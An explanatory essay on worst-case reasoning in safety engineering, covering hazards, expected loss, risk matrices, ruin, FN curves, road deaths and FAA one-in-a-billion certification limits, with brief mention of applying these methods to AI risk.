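# Worst-case reasoning in safety engineering and its use for artificial intelligence

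## Hazard, severity, probability and the meaning of "worst case"

Worst-case reasoning in safety engineering means designing a machine, plant or vehicle against the most severe failure it could plausibly suffer, even when milder failures are far more likely. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and chemical companies all do some version of it, under different rules. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, dates the formal methods mostly to the years after the Second World War, when airlines had to win over a public that distrusted flying, chemical plants were growing larger and handling deadlier substances, and the American military was building ballistic missiles. Engineers had previously learned from accidents, by finding the cause of a crash and avoiding it in the next design. After four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the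 fleet becoming operational, the Pentagon concluded that waiting for the first accident cost too much and, with nuclear weapons, was unacceptable.

People who worry about artificial intelligence have begun to borrow these methods. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building AI smarter than humans, a former ExxonMobil engineer applies refinery risk assessment to AI companies. People disagree about whether the methods work for AI, partly because nobody knows whether AI will bring an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors and capability grows rapidly in a self-reinforcing way. The dispute is hard to follow without the engineers' terms, whose meanings everyday speech tends to blur.

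### A tank and what can go wrong with it

A workshop has a steel tank of compressed air. A compressor fills the tank, a cut-off switch stops the compressor at the right pressure, a gauge shows the pressure, and a relief valve lets air out if the pressure still climbs too high. The gauge can leak, the relief valve can rust shut, and the tank can rupture and throw steel across the room. The tank and its figures are imaginary.

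A hazard is a state or source that can lead to harm. Here it is the compressed air, which is present whether or not an accident happens. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for military equipment, uses a similarly wide definition. Leveson, in her later book *Engineering a Safer World*, thinks this is too wide to help a designer, because an aircraft in flight would count as being in a hazardous state and no designer can keep aircraft on the ground. She keeps the word for states that a system should never enter, such as two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation. For the tank, that would be pressure above its rated limit. The wide definition is still useful, though, because it leaves open the option of doing without compressed air altogether. The philosopher Hansson, in *Safe Design* (2006), puts removing the danger first in his list of safe-design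 practices. For example, using a fireproof material is better than using a flammable one and keeping it cool.

Failure is a narrower term. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function, so the rusted valve has failed but the full tank has not. Accidents can happen without any failure. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced stray signals, as engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the onboard software responded to them by shutting down the engines. The spacecraft crashed, even though its legs and software had both met their specifications.

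Reliability engineers call a failure evident if operators notice it at once, such as a gauge that hisses as it leaks, and hidden if they notice it only when it is too late. A valve that has rusted stuck is a hidden failure, because it makes no sound and changes no reading until the pressure rises. The engineer writing for MIRI finds hidden failures more frightening because they often occur in equipment that people need only in an emergency.

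Severity is how bad the harm is if a given failure occurs. Probability is how likely that failure is over a stated period, typically a year. Without the period, probabilities can't be compared. A risk is a possible harm described by both its severity and its probability. Multiplying probability by severity for each outcome and adding the results gives the expected loss.

| Event | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Probability × cost |
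|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge leaks | 1 in 2 | $200 | $100 |
| Relief valve rusts shut | 1 in 20 | $3,000 | $150 |
| Tank ruptures | 1 in 10,000 | $4 million | $400 |

The expected loss is $650 a year. That sum covers repairs, the building and the machinery, but not the death of a worker in the rupture. This omission is common and deliberate. Companies that calculate expected financial losses usually sort injuries into ranked classes instead, from first aid up to death, because many would rather not put a price on a life.

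The 1 in 10,000 probability of a rupture already includes the effect of the relief valve. Suppose the cut-off switch jams and overfills the tank in one year out of 500. Without a relief valve, the tank would rupture each time. With a valve that has a 1 in 20 chance of being stuck, the probability falls to 1/500 × 1/20, or 1 in 10,000 per year. The risk that remains after all safeguards are in place is called the residual risk. Managers in mature industries commonly see the risk both with and without safeguards, since the difference is how much the safeguards reduce it. The former ExxonMobil engineer estimates that the highest single risk well-run companies routinely accept is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death, about the average American's annual chance of dying in a car crash.

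That multiplication works only if the switch and the valve fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards designers had assumed to be independent. If damp air corroded both the switch and the valve, for example, the chance of a rupture would rise from 1 in 10,000 back towards 1 in 500.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a thing does what its specification requires, over a stated time and under stated conditions. Definitions of safety vary more. Leveson defines it as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. The US Department of Defense defines it as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. Read literally, that definition rules out any tank of compressed air, because the tank could burst and hurt someone. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026),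 the safety handbook for American air traffic control, defines safety as the state in which the risk of harm is acceptable. A system can meet this definition, but whether it does depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept.

A chemical plant that meets its production targets every year while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A train's dead man's handle stops the train if the driver falls asleep. If the handle is so sensitive that it also trips whenever the driver sneezes, the train is safe but unreliable, because the unnecessary stops delay passengers without hurting them.

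Sometimes an engineer has to trade reliability against safety. If the workshop's owner orders a stronger tank, it will last longer before it fails, but when it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause more damage. (Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* uses nearly this example.) Setting the relief valve to open early does the opposite, keeping the tank intact but making the tools lose pressure at inconvenient moments.

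Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. This seems right as a general statement, and the Mars lander alone shows that reliability is not sufficient. But she also grants that preventing component failures works well for a simple physical system such as a corroding tank. Her criticism applies most strongly to systems in which many parts, including software and people, interact in ways that no single component's specification covers.

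### Four kinds of "case"

Four different descriptions of the tank's coming year can all be right. The most likely failure is a leaking gauge. The average outcome is a cost of $650, though no actual year will cost that, because a year costs nothing, $200, $3,000, $3,200 or millions. The worst credible case is the most severe outcome that nobody can dismiss as physically or practically implausible. For this tank, it is a burst at full pressure during working hours with people standing beside it. The worst imaginable case might be a fragment that flies through the wall and punctures a passing fuel tanker, which rolls burning into a school, but this case has no limit because someone can always imagine something worse, such as a second tanker.

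Engineers plan against the credible case because it is always possible to imagine something worse. According to the MIRI piece, the oil and gas industry counts an exploding reactor as credible but not a meteor strike on the plant. Cases between these two are harder to classify, because no law of physics separates the far-fetched from the merely unlikely. An assessor can ask whether anyone could reasonably expect to meet a given combination of bad conditions within the tank's working life, but someone still has to judge what is reasonable.

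The British government has an official procedure for defining a worst case. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the National Risk Register, the public list of threats to the country, calls for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible form of an event, excluding highly unlikely variations. The department that owns a risk assesses it, and experts help to write the scenario. A government paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) asks risk owners for a scenario that is "challenging yet plausible". The Cabinet Office warns that these scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen.

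None of those phrases contains a number, so the officials have to choose one. In the pandemic scenario in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials assume that up to 50% of the population falls ill with symptoms, and they rate the impact as catastrophic and the likelihood as 5–25%. Assuming 80% would have made the scenario worse and presumably less likely. The 50% figure is defensible, but it is the officials' choice and does not follow from physics or medicine.

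It matters who decides which accidents are plausible. The workshop's owner would have to pay for a blast wall, and so has a reason to judge a rupture in a crowded room implausible. Such judgments can also go out of date. Leveson notes that people tend to move closer to dangerous plants over time, for the jobs or the cheap land, so a release that would once have drifted over empty fields now reaches houses. Nuclear regulators deal with the problem partly by defining design-basis accidents in advance, which a plant must be designed to withstand without endangering the public. Aviation authorities sort failures into severity classes.

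### Known and unknown probabilities

Decision theorists use the word "risk" in a specialized sense, which causes confusion. They call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, and "under uncertainty" when the probabilities are unknown or not known precisely enough. Hansson gives roulette as an example of the first and a choice between two dinner parties as an example of the second. Uncertainty also covers cases where the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

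Hansson argues that, strictly speaking, probabilities are known only for dice, coins, roulette wheels and similar devices, and only in textbook problems that stipulate the device is fair. Nearly all other decisions are made under uncertainty, so engineers who treat the probabilities as known are choosing to simplify the decision.

The strength of the evidence for the tank's figures varies a good deal. A supplier's records of thousands of gauges could provide solid support for the 1 in 2, although those gauges may not have hung in workshops as damp as this one. The 1 in 10,000 has much less support. Nobody has ten thousand years of records for the tank, so the figure comes from multiplying two other figures and assuming that the switch and the valve fail independently.

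People's behaviour is even harder to quantify. Drivers have been known to go faster or brake later in cars with better brakes, and workers who trust a new relief valve may stop checking the pressure gauge. The probability of an intelligence explosion is the hardest to estimate because there are no past cases to count.

### The risk matrix

Many organisations respond to shaky figures by giving up on exact ones. They sort severity and probability into a few broad classes and look up the combination in a table called a risk matrix. The Department of Defense uses this one:

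| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The table's columns show how bad the accident would be, and its rows show how likely it is. "Catastrophic" starts at one death or a loss of $10 million, and "negligible" means a loss of less than $100,000 and no injury that causes a lost working day. The leaking gauge is frequent and negligible, so its risk is rated Medium. The rupture is remote but could kill someone, so its risk is rated Serious. Nothing in the catastrophic column is rated Low. A separate row, "eliminated", is for hazards that are no longer present, and the standard does not allow training, warnings or protective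 equipment to justify using it.

An assessor who scores the rusted valve by its repair bill will rate it Low, while one who considers that a stuck valve can let an overfilled tank burst will rate it Serious. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) lists this sort of ambiguity among several defects, since different users can give the same risks opposite ratings. It also shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. When the frequent hazards are mild and the rare ones severe, the ratings can be worse than chance. The workshop tank has this pattern, as most machinery probably does.

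*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example that Cox and his colleagues based on an earlier edition of the military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably fall in the highest frequency class, but the severity of an ounce counts as negligible and that of ten pounds as marginal or critical, so the matrix rates the small leak Medium and the large one High. Over a week, however, the small leak spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

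The arithmetic is correct, but total volume is a good measure of harm only if harm grows in proportion to it. An ounce at a time might evaporate where ten pounds would reach a drain, and then the matrix could be right. The example does show that the classes discard the information needed to tell whether it is.

Krisper would replace matrices with full calculations that use ranges and probability distributions. Leveson points out that the numbers for such calculations usually do not exist early in a design, when removing a hazard is cheapest, and that rough judgements of likelihood are usually adequate then. Both can be right, because a matrix is adequate for a first sorting of hazards but is a poor tool for dividing up a safety budget.

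The catastrophic class has a minimum severity but no maximum, so a rupture that kills one fitter and a gas release that kills a town's residents belong in the same column. This defect is less well known but matters more for worst-case planning. Companies whose accidents could kill tens, hundreds or thousands of people therefore typically use an extended matrix, with further classes beyond a single death.

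## Why a rare catastrophe can outweigh frequent minor failures

An engineer might spend most of a safety budget guarding against an accident that will probably never happen. She can defend this choice by arguing that the accident would do enough harm to outweigh its rarity, that nobody could recover from it, that nobody could learn from it in time, or that many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over years. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

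### Expected loss

An imaginary chemical plant has 100 small failures a year, mostly leaking seals and tripped pumps, which cost $10,000 each, or $1 million in total. The plant could also explode and wreck part of the neighbouring city, at a cost of $50 billion. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 10,000 a year, its expected cost is $5 million a year, five times that of all the small failures combined.

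The plant has only about a 0.2% chance of an explosion in 20 years, so a manager who looks through its records for that period will almost certainly find only small problems, such as seal and pump failures. Over the same 20 years, 500 such plants will spend $10 billion on small failures and suffer, on average, one explosion costing $50 billion.

This argument requires a common unit for all the losses and a roughly correct probability. The second requirement is harder to meet. If the chance of an explosion is below 1 in 50,000 a year, the small failures cause the greater expected loss, but a manager cannot tell from 20 years without an explosion whether the chance is above or below that figure. Calculated probabilities can also be wrong by enough to change which expected loss is greater.

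Spending more on the risk with the largest expected loss is also not always the best use of money. Suppose $1 million would buy either seals that prevent half the small failures, saving $500,000 a year, or a blast wall that cuts the expected cost of an explosion by 2%, saving $100,000. The seals are the better purchase. According to the engineer writing for MIRI, industry treats financial risks this way, looking for high benefits relative to cost, but for risks to life it concentrates on reducing the highest ones to an acceptable level.

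The expected loss also depends on whose losses are counted. A company worth $5 billion cannot lose more than $5 billion, so its expected loss from the explosion is $500,000 a year, half of what it spends on seals and pumps. If it considered only its own money, it would fix the seals first, and the city would bear the other $45 billion in losses if the explosion happened. Even for those who bear the loss, the expected loss can be too low a measure. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of Dutch industrial and flood policy, points out that when people cannot buy full insurance at a fair price, bearing a risk typically costs them more than the expected loss.

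Some people object to multiplying probability by harm at all. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, compares a 10% chance of a one-gram grain of sand falling on your head with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a one-kilogram stone doing so. The average weight is 0.1 grams in both cases, but only the stone is worth worrying about. Momal, who worked at the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, concludes that averages are a profoundly misleading way to think about disasters. That seems too strong, since the problem in his example comes from measuring harm in grams. A kilogram of sand falling one grain at a time injures nobody, so anyone who multiplied probability by injury would rank the stone far above the sand. But he is right that measuring harm in money can lead to the same mistake, because losing $50 billion at once can damage a city in ways that losing $5 million a year for 10,000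 years would not.

### Ruin

A company can lose $1 million every year and keep operating, but a single loss large enough to bankrupt it can close it permanently. Even a small yearly risk of such a loss adds up over time. If a plant has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in an explosion, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Someone who owns 100 of these plants has much more predictable losses. About one plant explodes each year, and the owner can budget for that, insure against it and rebuild. The average describes the owner's losses well, but it is no use to the people who live beside the plant that explodes, because they lose their homes entirely.

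The same applies to people who take such risks themselves. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, puts the yearly chance of dying from mountain climbing at about 1 in 100. A climbing club with 100 members can expect roughly one death a year and can keep recruiting, but a member who climbs for 30 years at that rate has about a 26% chance of dying from it.

Averages become even less informative when the surviving plants grow in value. Suppose each plant gains 5% a year until it explodes. After a century, about 37% of the plants are worth 131 times their starting value, and the rest have been destroyed. The average, counting destroyed plants as worth nothing, is about 48 times the starting value. That average suggests an excellent investment, even though no plant is worth that amount and most have exploded.

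This argument assumes that the loss is permanent, that the people deciding have only one of whatever is at stake, and that the danger continues year after year. Its weakness is that it provides no threshold below which a risk is acceptable. Even a plant with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of ruin has only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Nobody can avoid every chance of ruin, since driving to work carries one, so someone has to choose how much risk to accept.

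During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. In an account reprinted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the physicist Arthur Compton decided before anyone had done the calculations that he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in 1,000,000. Regulators are usually less exact. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, takes the view that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept however unlikely they are. It also reports the complaint that absolute limits on risk can lead officials to plan for unrealistic worst cases, causing needless alarm and overly expensive protection.

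The 37% also depends on the danger staying the same for a century. If the yearly chance of ruin started at 1% and engineers halved it every ten years, the plant's chance of surviving the century would be about 82%.

### Learning

Engineers make failures less likely partly by studying past ones, which works well for small, frequent failures. If a plant with 100 small failures a year fits better seals and the count drops to 60, its engineers can tell within a year or so that the seals work. If they cut the annual chance of an explosion from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, they would have to wait thousands of years to see the difference.

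In 1969, a dispute began in American nuclear regulation over reactors that might fail to shut down after an ordinary disturbance. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the regulators' staff set an informal goal that any single accident scenario should have a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. Confirming that a reactor met that goal would have taken generations of operating experience.

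According to the argument from learning, engineers can leave many small failures to trial and error, but they have to think about a catastrophe beforehand because they may not get a second trial. The engineer writing for MIRI similarly argues that when operators notice a failure at once, they get feedback and can usually fix it in time, unless it is utterly catastrophic.

People do learn from catastrophes that happen to others. TU Delft describes Dutch policy on major industrial hazards as strongly driven by accidents. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 3,000 people, but the owners of other chemical plants could still change their practices afterwards. A catastrophe rules out a second trial completely only if it destroys everyone who could have used the lesson, and few industrial accidents come close to that.

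A large accident may also begin as a small one. In the 1960s General Electric argued that the accidents American regulators had chosen for reactor design left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones, an argument that Wellock calls prescient. So nobody can safely decide which failures to learn from by trial and error and which to prevent in advance without first asking what each small failure could lead to. Counting small failures is not enough, since a low rate of minor injuries can be a misleading guide to the danger of an explosion.

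The argument also depends on the assumption that forethought can replace experience. Engineers may be able to foresee how a pressure vessel will burst because they have burst many in tests. They have much less evidence about a catastrophe unlike anything they have tested. In that case, the lack of a second trial is a reason not only to plan but also to proceed slowly or not at all.

### A hundred deaths together or apart

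In the calculations so far, a death counts the same no matter how many other people die with it. Many regulators give extra weight to deaths that happen together, using a method that goes back to the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer. In 1967 Farmer proposed judging a reactor by a range of possible accidents, each with its own probability. He graphed the size of a radioactive release against its probability and drew a line to mark the limit. He bent the line to require large releases to be even rarer because, Wellock writes, he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

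Both axes of such a graph are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies by ten. If the line has a slope of −1, an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare, and the expected harm is the same at every point on the line. If the slope is −2, it must be 100 times as rare. According to Momal, Farmer started from a line with a slope of −1 but then proposed a steeper limit. The formula Momal fits to that limit gives a slope of about −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be roughly 30 times as rare.

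Later regulators measured accidents by deaths instead of radiation. Their graphs, called FN curves, show how often accidents at a site kill n or more people. TU Delft writes the limit on the yearly frequency of such accidents as C/n^α, where C is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least one person and α is the steepness of the line. For industrial sites in the Netherlands, C is 1 in 1,000 and α is 2. The table compares that limit with a line that starts at the same point and has a slope of −1.

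| Deaths in one accident (at least) | Limit with slope −1 | Dutch limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million years | 1 in 1 billion years |

At the frequency in the middle column, accidents that kill exactly 100 people cause an average of one death per 1,000 years, the same as single-death accidents at their own limit. At the Dutch frequency, they cause an average of one death per 100,000 years. If the Dutch line is read as a measure of how bad accidents are, each death in a 100-death accident counts 100 times as much as a death on its own.

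Countries disagree about how strict to be. Britain's HSE considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based that limit on the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The Dutch limit for 50 or more deaths is 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter, although Dutch authorities may exceed it if they justify doing so. Jongejan found that the Dutch government was also inconsistent, because its industrial limits gave extra weight to large death tolls while its cost-benefit studies of flood defences counted every death equally.

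Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that these lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example in which accidents that kill n or more people may happen at most 1/n times a year. One system kills 10 people once every 10 years, and another kills 100 people once every 100 years, so both are exactly at the limit. An inspector then assesses them as one system and, for fairness, doubles the limit. Together, the systems have 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more people, against an allowance of 0.2, and 0.01 that kill 100, against an allowance of 0.02. The combined system therefore uses at most 55% of its allowance, although neither system has become safer.

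This happens because the test depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line. Evans and Verlander compare it to rules such as maximin, which judge an option only by its worst outcome. They would instead score each size of accident by how bad it is, multiply each score by the accident's frequency and add the results. Their objection is sound, but it applies to the line, not to giving extra weight to large accidents. Someone who thinks 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 spread across several can give the large accident a higher score than the smaller ones combined.

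People disagree about whether deaths that happen together should count for more than the same number spread out. A village of 300 people that loses 100 of them in one night may also lose its doctor, its school and the relatives who would have looked after the orphans. A hundred deaths scattered across a country would not do that much damage to any one village. But each of the 100 victims loses just as much either way. *Assessing risky social situations* notes that welfare economists have reached no consensus about how to judge risks to a whole society. The utilitarian approach adds up everyone's expected wellbeing, so concentrating the deaths makes no difference unless it causes someone further harm.

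Later studies have given little support to Farmer's belief about public opinion. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, found that people valued safety substantially more on the London Underground than on the roads. The difference came from concerns about control, voluntariness and responsibility, and apparently not at all from the possibility of a large accident. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, observes that many government agencies give large accidents extra weight without evidence that ordinary people want them to.

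Experts may not treat risk as proportional to probability, especially for severe accidents. Momal asked his IRSN colleagues how far they would have to cut an accident's probability to reduce its risk by a factor of two, three, five or ten. Of the 37 who filled in the questionnaire, up to half gave proportional answers for an accident with a controlled release of radiation, but at most 30% did so for one on the scale of Fukushima. The others wanted larger cuts, and on average their cuts were larger for the Fukushima-scale accident. But many respondents found the questions extremely hard and seem to have used a rule of thumb, such as squaring the factor, so the answers are weak evidence of what they value.

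Extra weight for a large accident is easiest to defend when it represents specific harms beyond the deaths, such as orphaned children or a closed school. An assessor can count those harms directly. It is hard to see why they should grow with the square of the death toll, as a slope of −2 implies.

### Road traffic

Road crashes are a good test of this reasoning because they are common and mostly small, but together they kill an enormous number of people. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) reports 1.16 million road deaths in 2025. More than ten airliners carrying 300 people each would have to crash every day, with no survivors, to match that toll. Someone who ranked dangers by the worst single accident would still rank flying above driving, since few road crashes kill more people than a bus can hold.

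Expected loss correctly ranks frequent minor failures above a rare catastrophe when their combined losses are greater. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026) estimates that crashes cost most countries 3% of their gross domestic product. A small individual risk can add up to a loss that large if enough people share it. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a death through a technical fault. On average, 1,000 of these cars would cause one death every 100 years, while 10 million would cause 100 deaths every year, even though each car is just as safe.

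A slope of −2 gives large accidents too much weight for setting priorities across different risks. On that scale, one accident a year that kills 1,000 people counts as much as a million accidents that kill one person each, which is nearly the world's yearly road toll. Dutch officials use their line to judge individual factories, not to set priorities for the world, but anyone who applied this weighting to transport would neglect most of the people who die in transport accidents.

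The argument from learning fits roads better. Crashes provide plenty of evidence about what works, and WHO reports that the global road death rate fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, while the number of vehicles grew by more than a billion. Ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021. In WHO's African region, however, deaths rose by 17%, so the chance to learn from frequent accidents is not enough to make roads safer without money for better roads and enforcement of speed limits.

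Defenders of severity-first planning can fairly reply that flying kills few people partly because the industry worked so hard to prevent crashes. The low death toll therefore does not show that the effort was wasted, but neither does this reply show that the next dollar should go to aviation. Fear of a spectacular accident can even increase total deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and fatal highway crashes increased.

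The road toll is also so large that a rare catastrophe would have to be enormous to match it in expected deaths. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year would have to kill 11.6 billion people, more than are alive. Expected deaths among the living therefore cannot justify ranking even human extinction at that probability above road traffic. Someone who ranks it higher has to appeal to ruin, arguing that road crashes leave a population that can go on living and build safer roads, while extinction leaves nobody.

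## Aircraft certification and the one-in-a-billion limit

Airliners rarely crash partly because their makers must show, before an aircraft carries passengers, that its worst failures are almost impossible. In the United States, the latest version of the binding rule, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that any failure condition that would kill several people be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The rule does not give a number for "extremely improbable". The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from FAA circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to comply.

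### Five classes of severity

Assessors rate a failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, not by which part fails. A broken sensor might be trivial in one aircraft and deadly in another. The FAA has five severity classes, and the allowed probability of a failure falls as its severity rises.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
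| No safety effect | Passengers are inconvenienced | No limit |
| Minor | The crew has slightly more work, or passengers are uncomfortable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Safety margins shrink significantly, and people may be injured | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | The crew is too overloaded to be relied on, or a few people are seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion, or 10^-9 |

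Starting from minor, the limit becomes 100 times stricter with each step up in severity. The limits are approximate because failure data are rarely precise. A manufacturer can exceed the hazardous and catastrophic limits by a factor of three and still comply, and minor conditions require no calculation. The FAA also defines the limits in words. A hazardous condition may occur a few times over the total life of all aircraft of a type, while a catastrophic one is not expected to occur at all.

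Canada's aviation regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused because this would have broken with long-standing practice and with the European definitions. The FAA had also proposed guidance defining the "small number" of deaths in the hazardous class as one. It dropped the guidance after Airbus, Boeing and others objected, partly because it is hard to predict whether a failure will kill one person or several. Manufacturers can therefore set the boundary between hazardous and catastrophic failures in different places, even though the probability limit for catastrophic failures is 100 times stricter. Like the military's risk matrix, the scale has no class above catastrophic.

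### Where the figure comes from

British regulators worked out the basis for the limit in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. According to the FAA, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours.

Checking that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved onerous. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

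1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and the figure has not changed since.

None of the three inputs is exact, and the figure of 100 catastrophic conditions is the weakest, since the regulators assumed it to avoid a laborious calculation. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, they would together cause one accident per million hours, which is the rate of severe accidents from all causes in the original calculation.

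The limit also allows more crashes than its name suggests. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, for a total of 75 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 7% chance of occurring in that fleet. A hundred such conditions would together cause an average of 7.5 catastrophic accidents.

The FAA replies that the numbers are not targets for accident rates and that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. This is a fair defence of the rules as a whole but weaker evidence for the one-in-a-billion figure, because the good record could have come mostly from the ban on catastrophic single failures.

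### Assuming that any one part will fail

The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single component will fail during any one flight, however unlikely the failure is. It would therefore reject a design in which the failure of one valve alone could cause a crash, even if that valve failed only once in 10 billion hours, ten times less often than the probability limit allows. Under the probability limit alone, a manufacturer could make an aircraft's safety depend on one very reliable part.

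The single-failure rule is not enough by itself either, so a design has to pass both tests. If an aircraft needs only one of its two valves to work, no single valve failure can bring it down. But if each valve fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit.

The single-failure rule is the older of the two. The FAA added probabilities because aircraft were gaining more safety-critical systems, and engineers needed a way to judge whether complicated backup arrangements were good enough. The numbers were meant to supplement engineering judgment, and a manufacturer that meets the 10^-9 figure can still fail certification if experience indicates that the accident could happen.

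The best reason to ignore the probability of a single part's failure, even when it seems tiny, is that a tiny failure rate is very hard to verify, and if the part has no backup, a wrong estimate could lead to the loss of the aircraft. The previous version of the circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), warned that even extensive service without a given failure "can never be enough" to prove that it won't happen. It allows an exception only when any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that the failure would not occur, and manufacturers may not use a probability calculation to argue for the exception. Separate rules cover bursting engine rotors and flying propeller debris, so the principle does not apply to everything even in aviation.

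Manufacturers have challenged the FAA's treatment of single failures. When the FAA was writing a related rule on how system failures affect the loads on an aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator asked it to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. The FAA, with Boeing's support, kept them in the rule because it concluded that excluding them would reduce safety. The European version of the rule does not explicitly mention single failures. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can show that a single failure is that improbable, and if someone can, the FAA is making manufacturers pay for protection they don't need.

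### A fault tree with two channels

An imaginary airliner has two flight-control channels, A and B, and can fly safely on either. Losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and the average flight lasts 2.5 hours.

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with the accident and branches down to the failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent failures that must happen together, as with the compressed-air tank. If any one of several causes is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small.

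Each channel has a 1 in 40,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the accident cannot happen unless both fail. The chance that both fail is 1/40,000 × 1/40,000, or 1 in 1.6 billion per flight. Dividing by the 2.5 hours of flight gives 1 in 4 billion per flight hour, which is a quarter of the one-in-a-billion limit.

That calculation assumes both channels are working at take-off. Suppose instead that B is a standby, that nothing warns the crew when it fails, and that mechanics test it only every 1,000 flight hours. By the end of that interval, there is about a 1 in 100 chance that B has already failed. The probability of losing both channels is then 1/100,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million per flight hour. This is 100 times the limit, although neither channel has become less reliable. (Averaged over the whole interval, it is about 50 times the limit.)

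Testing B every 10 hours would reduce the chance of a hidden failure to 1 in 10,000 and bring the design back to one in a billion. An automatic test before every flight would restore the original 1 in 4 billion. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to tests by mechanics where practical.

In 1991 a hidden failure contributed to the crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767, which killed 223 people. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the current rule, the aircraft took off with undetected contamination in a valve in the system controlling its thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing. A short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight.

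The current rule, finalised 33 years later, sets extra conditions for catastrophes that need only two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical, that the remaining risk would be no worse than 1 in 100,000 per hour if the hidden failure had already happened, and that the probability of the hidden failures is at most 1 in 1,000. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a pair of failures has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight but still breaks the rule, because the hidden one has a probability of 4 in 1,000 and too many aircraft would be flying one failure away from a crash.

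Suppose that both channels are visible to the crew again, but sit in the same equipment bay, where a fluid leak can disable both at once. If this happens at a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, the tree gains a branch whose rate is 100 times the limit and 400 times the rate of two independent failures. Testing the channels more often would not help, because both work until the leak.

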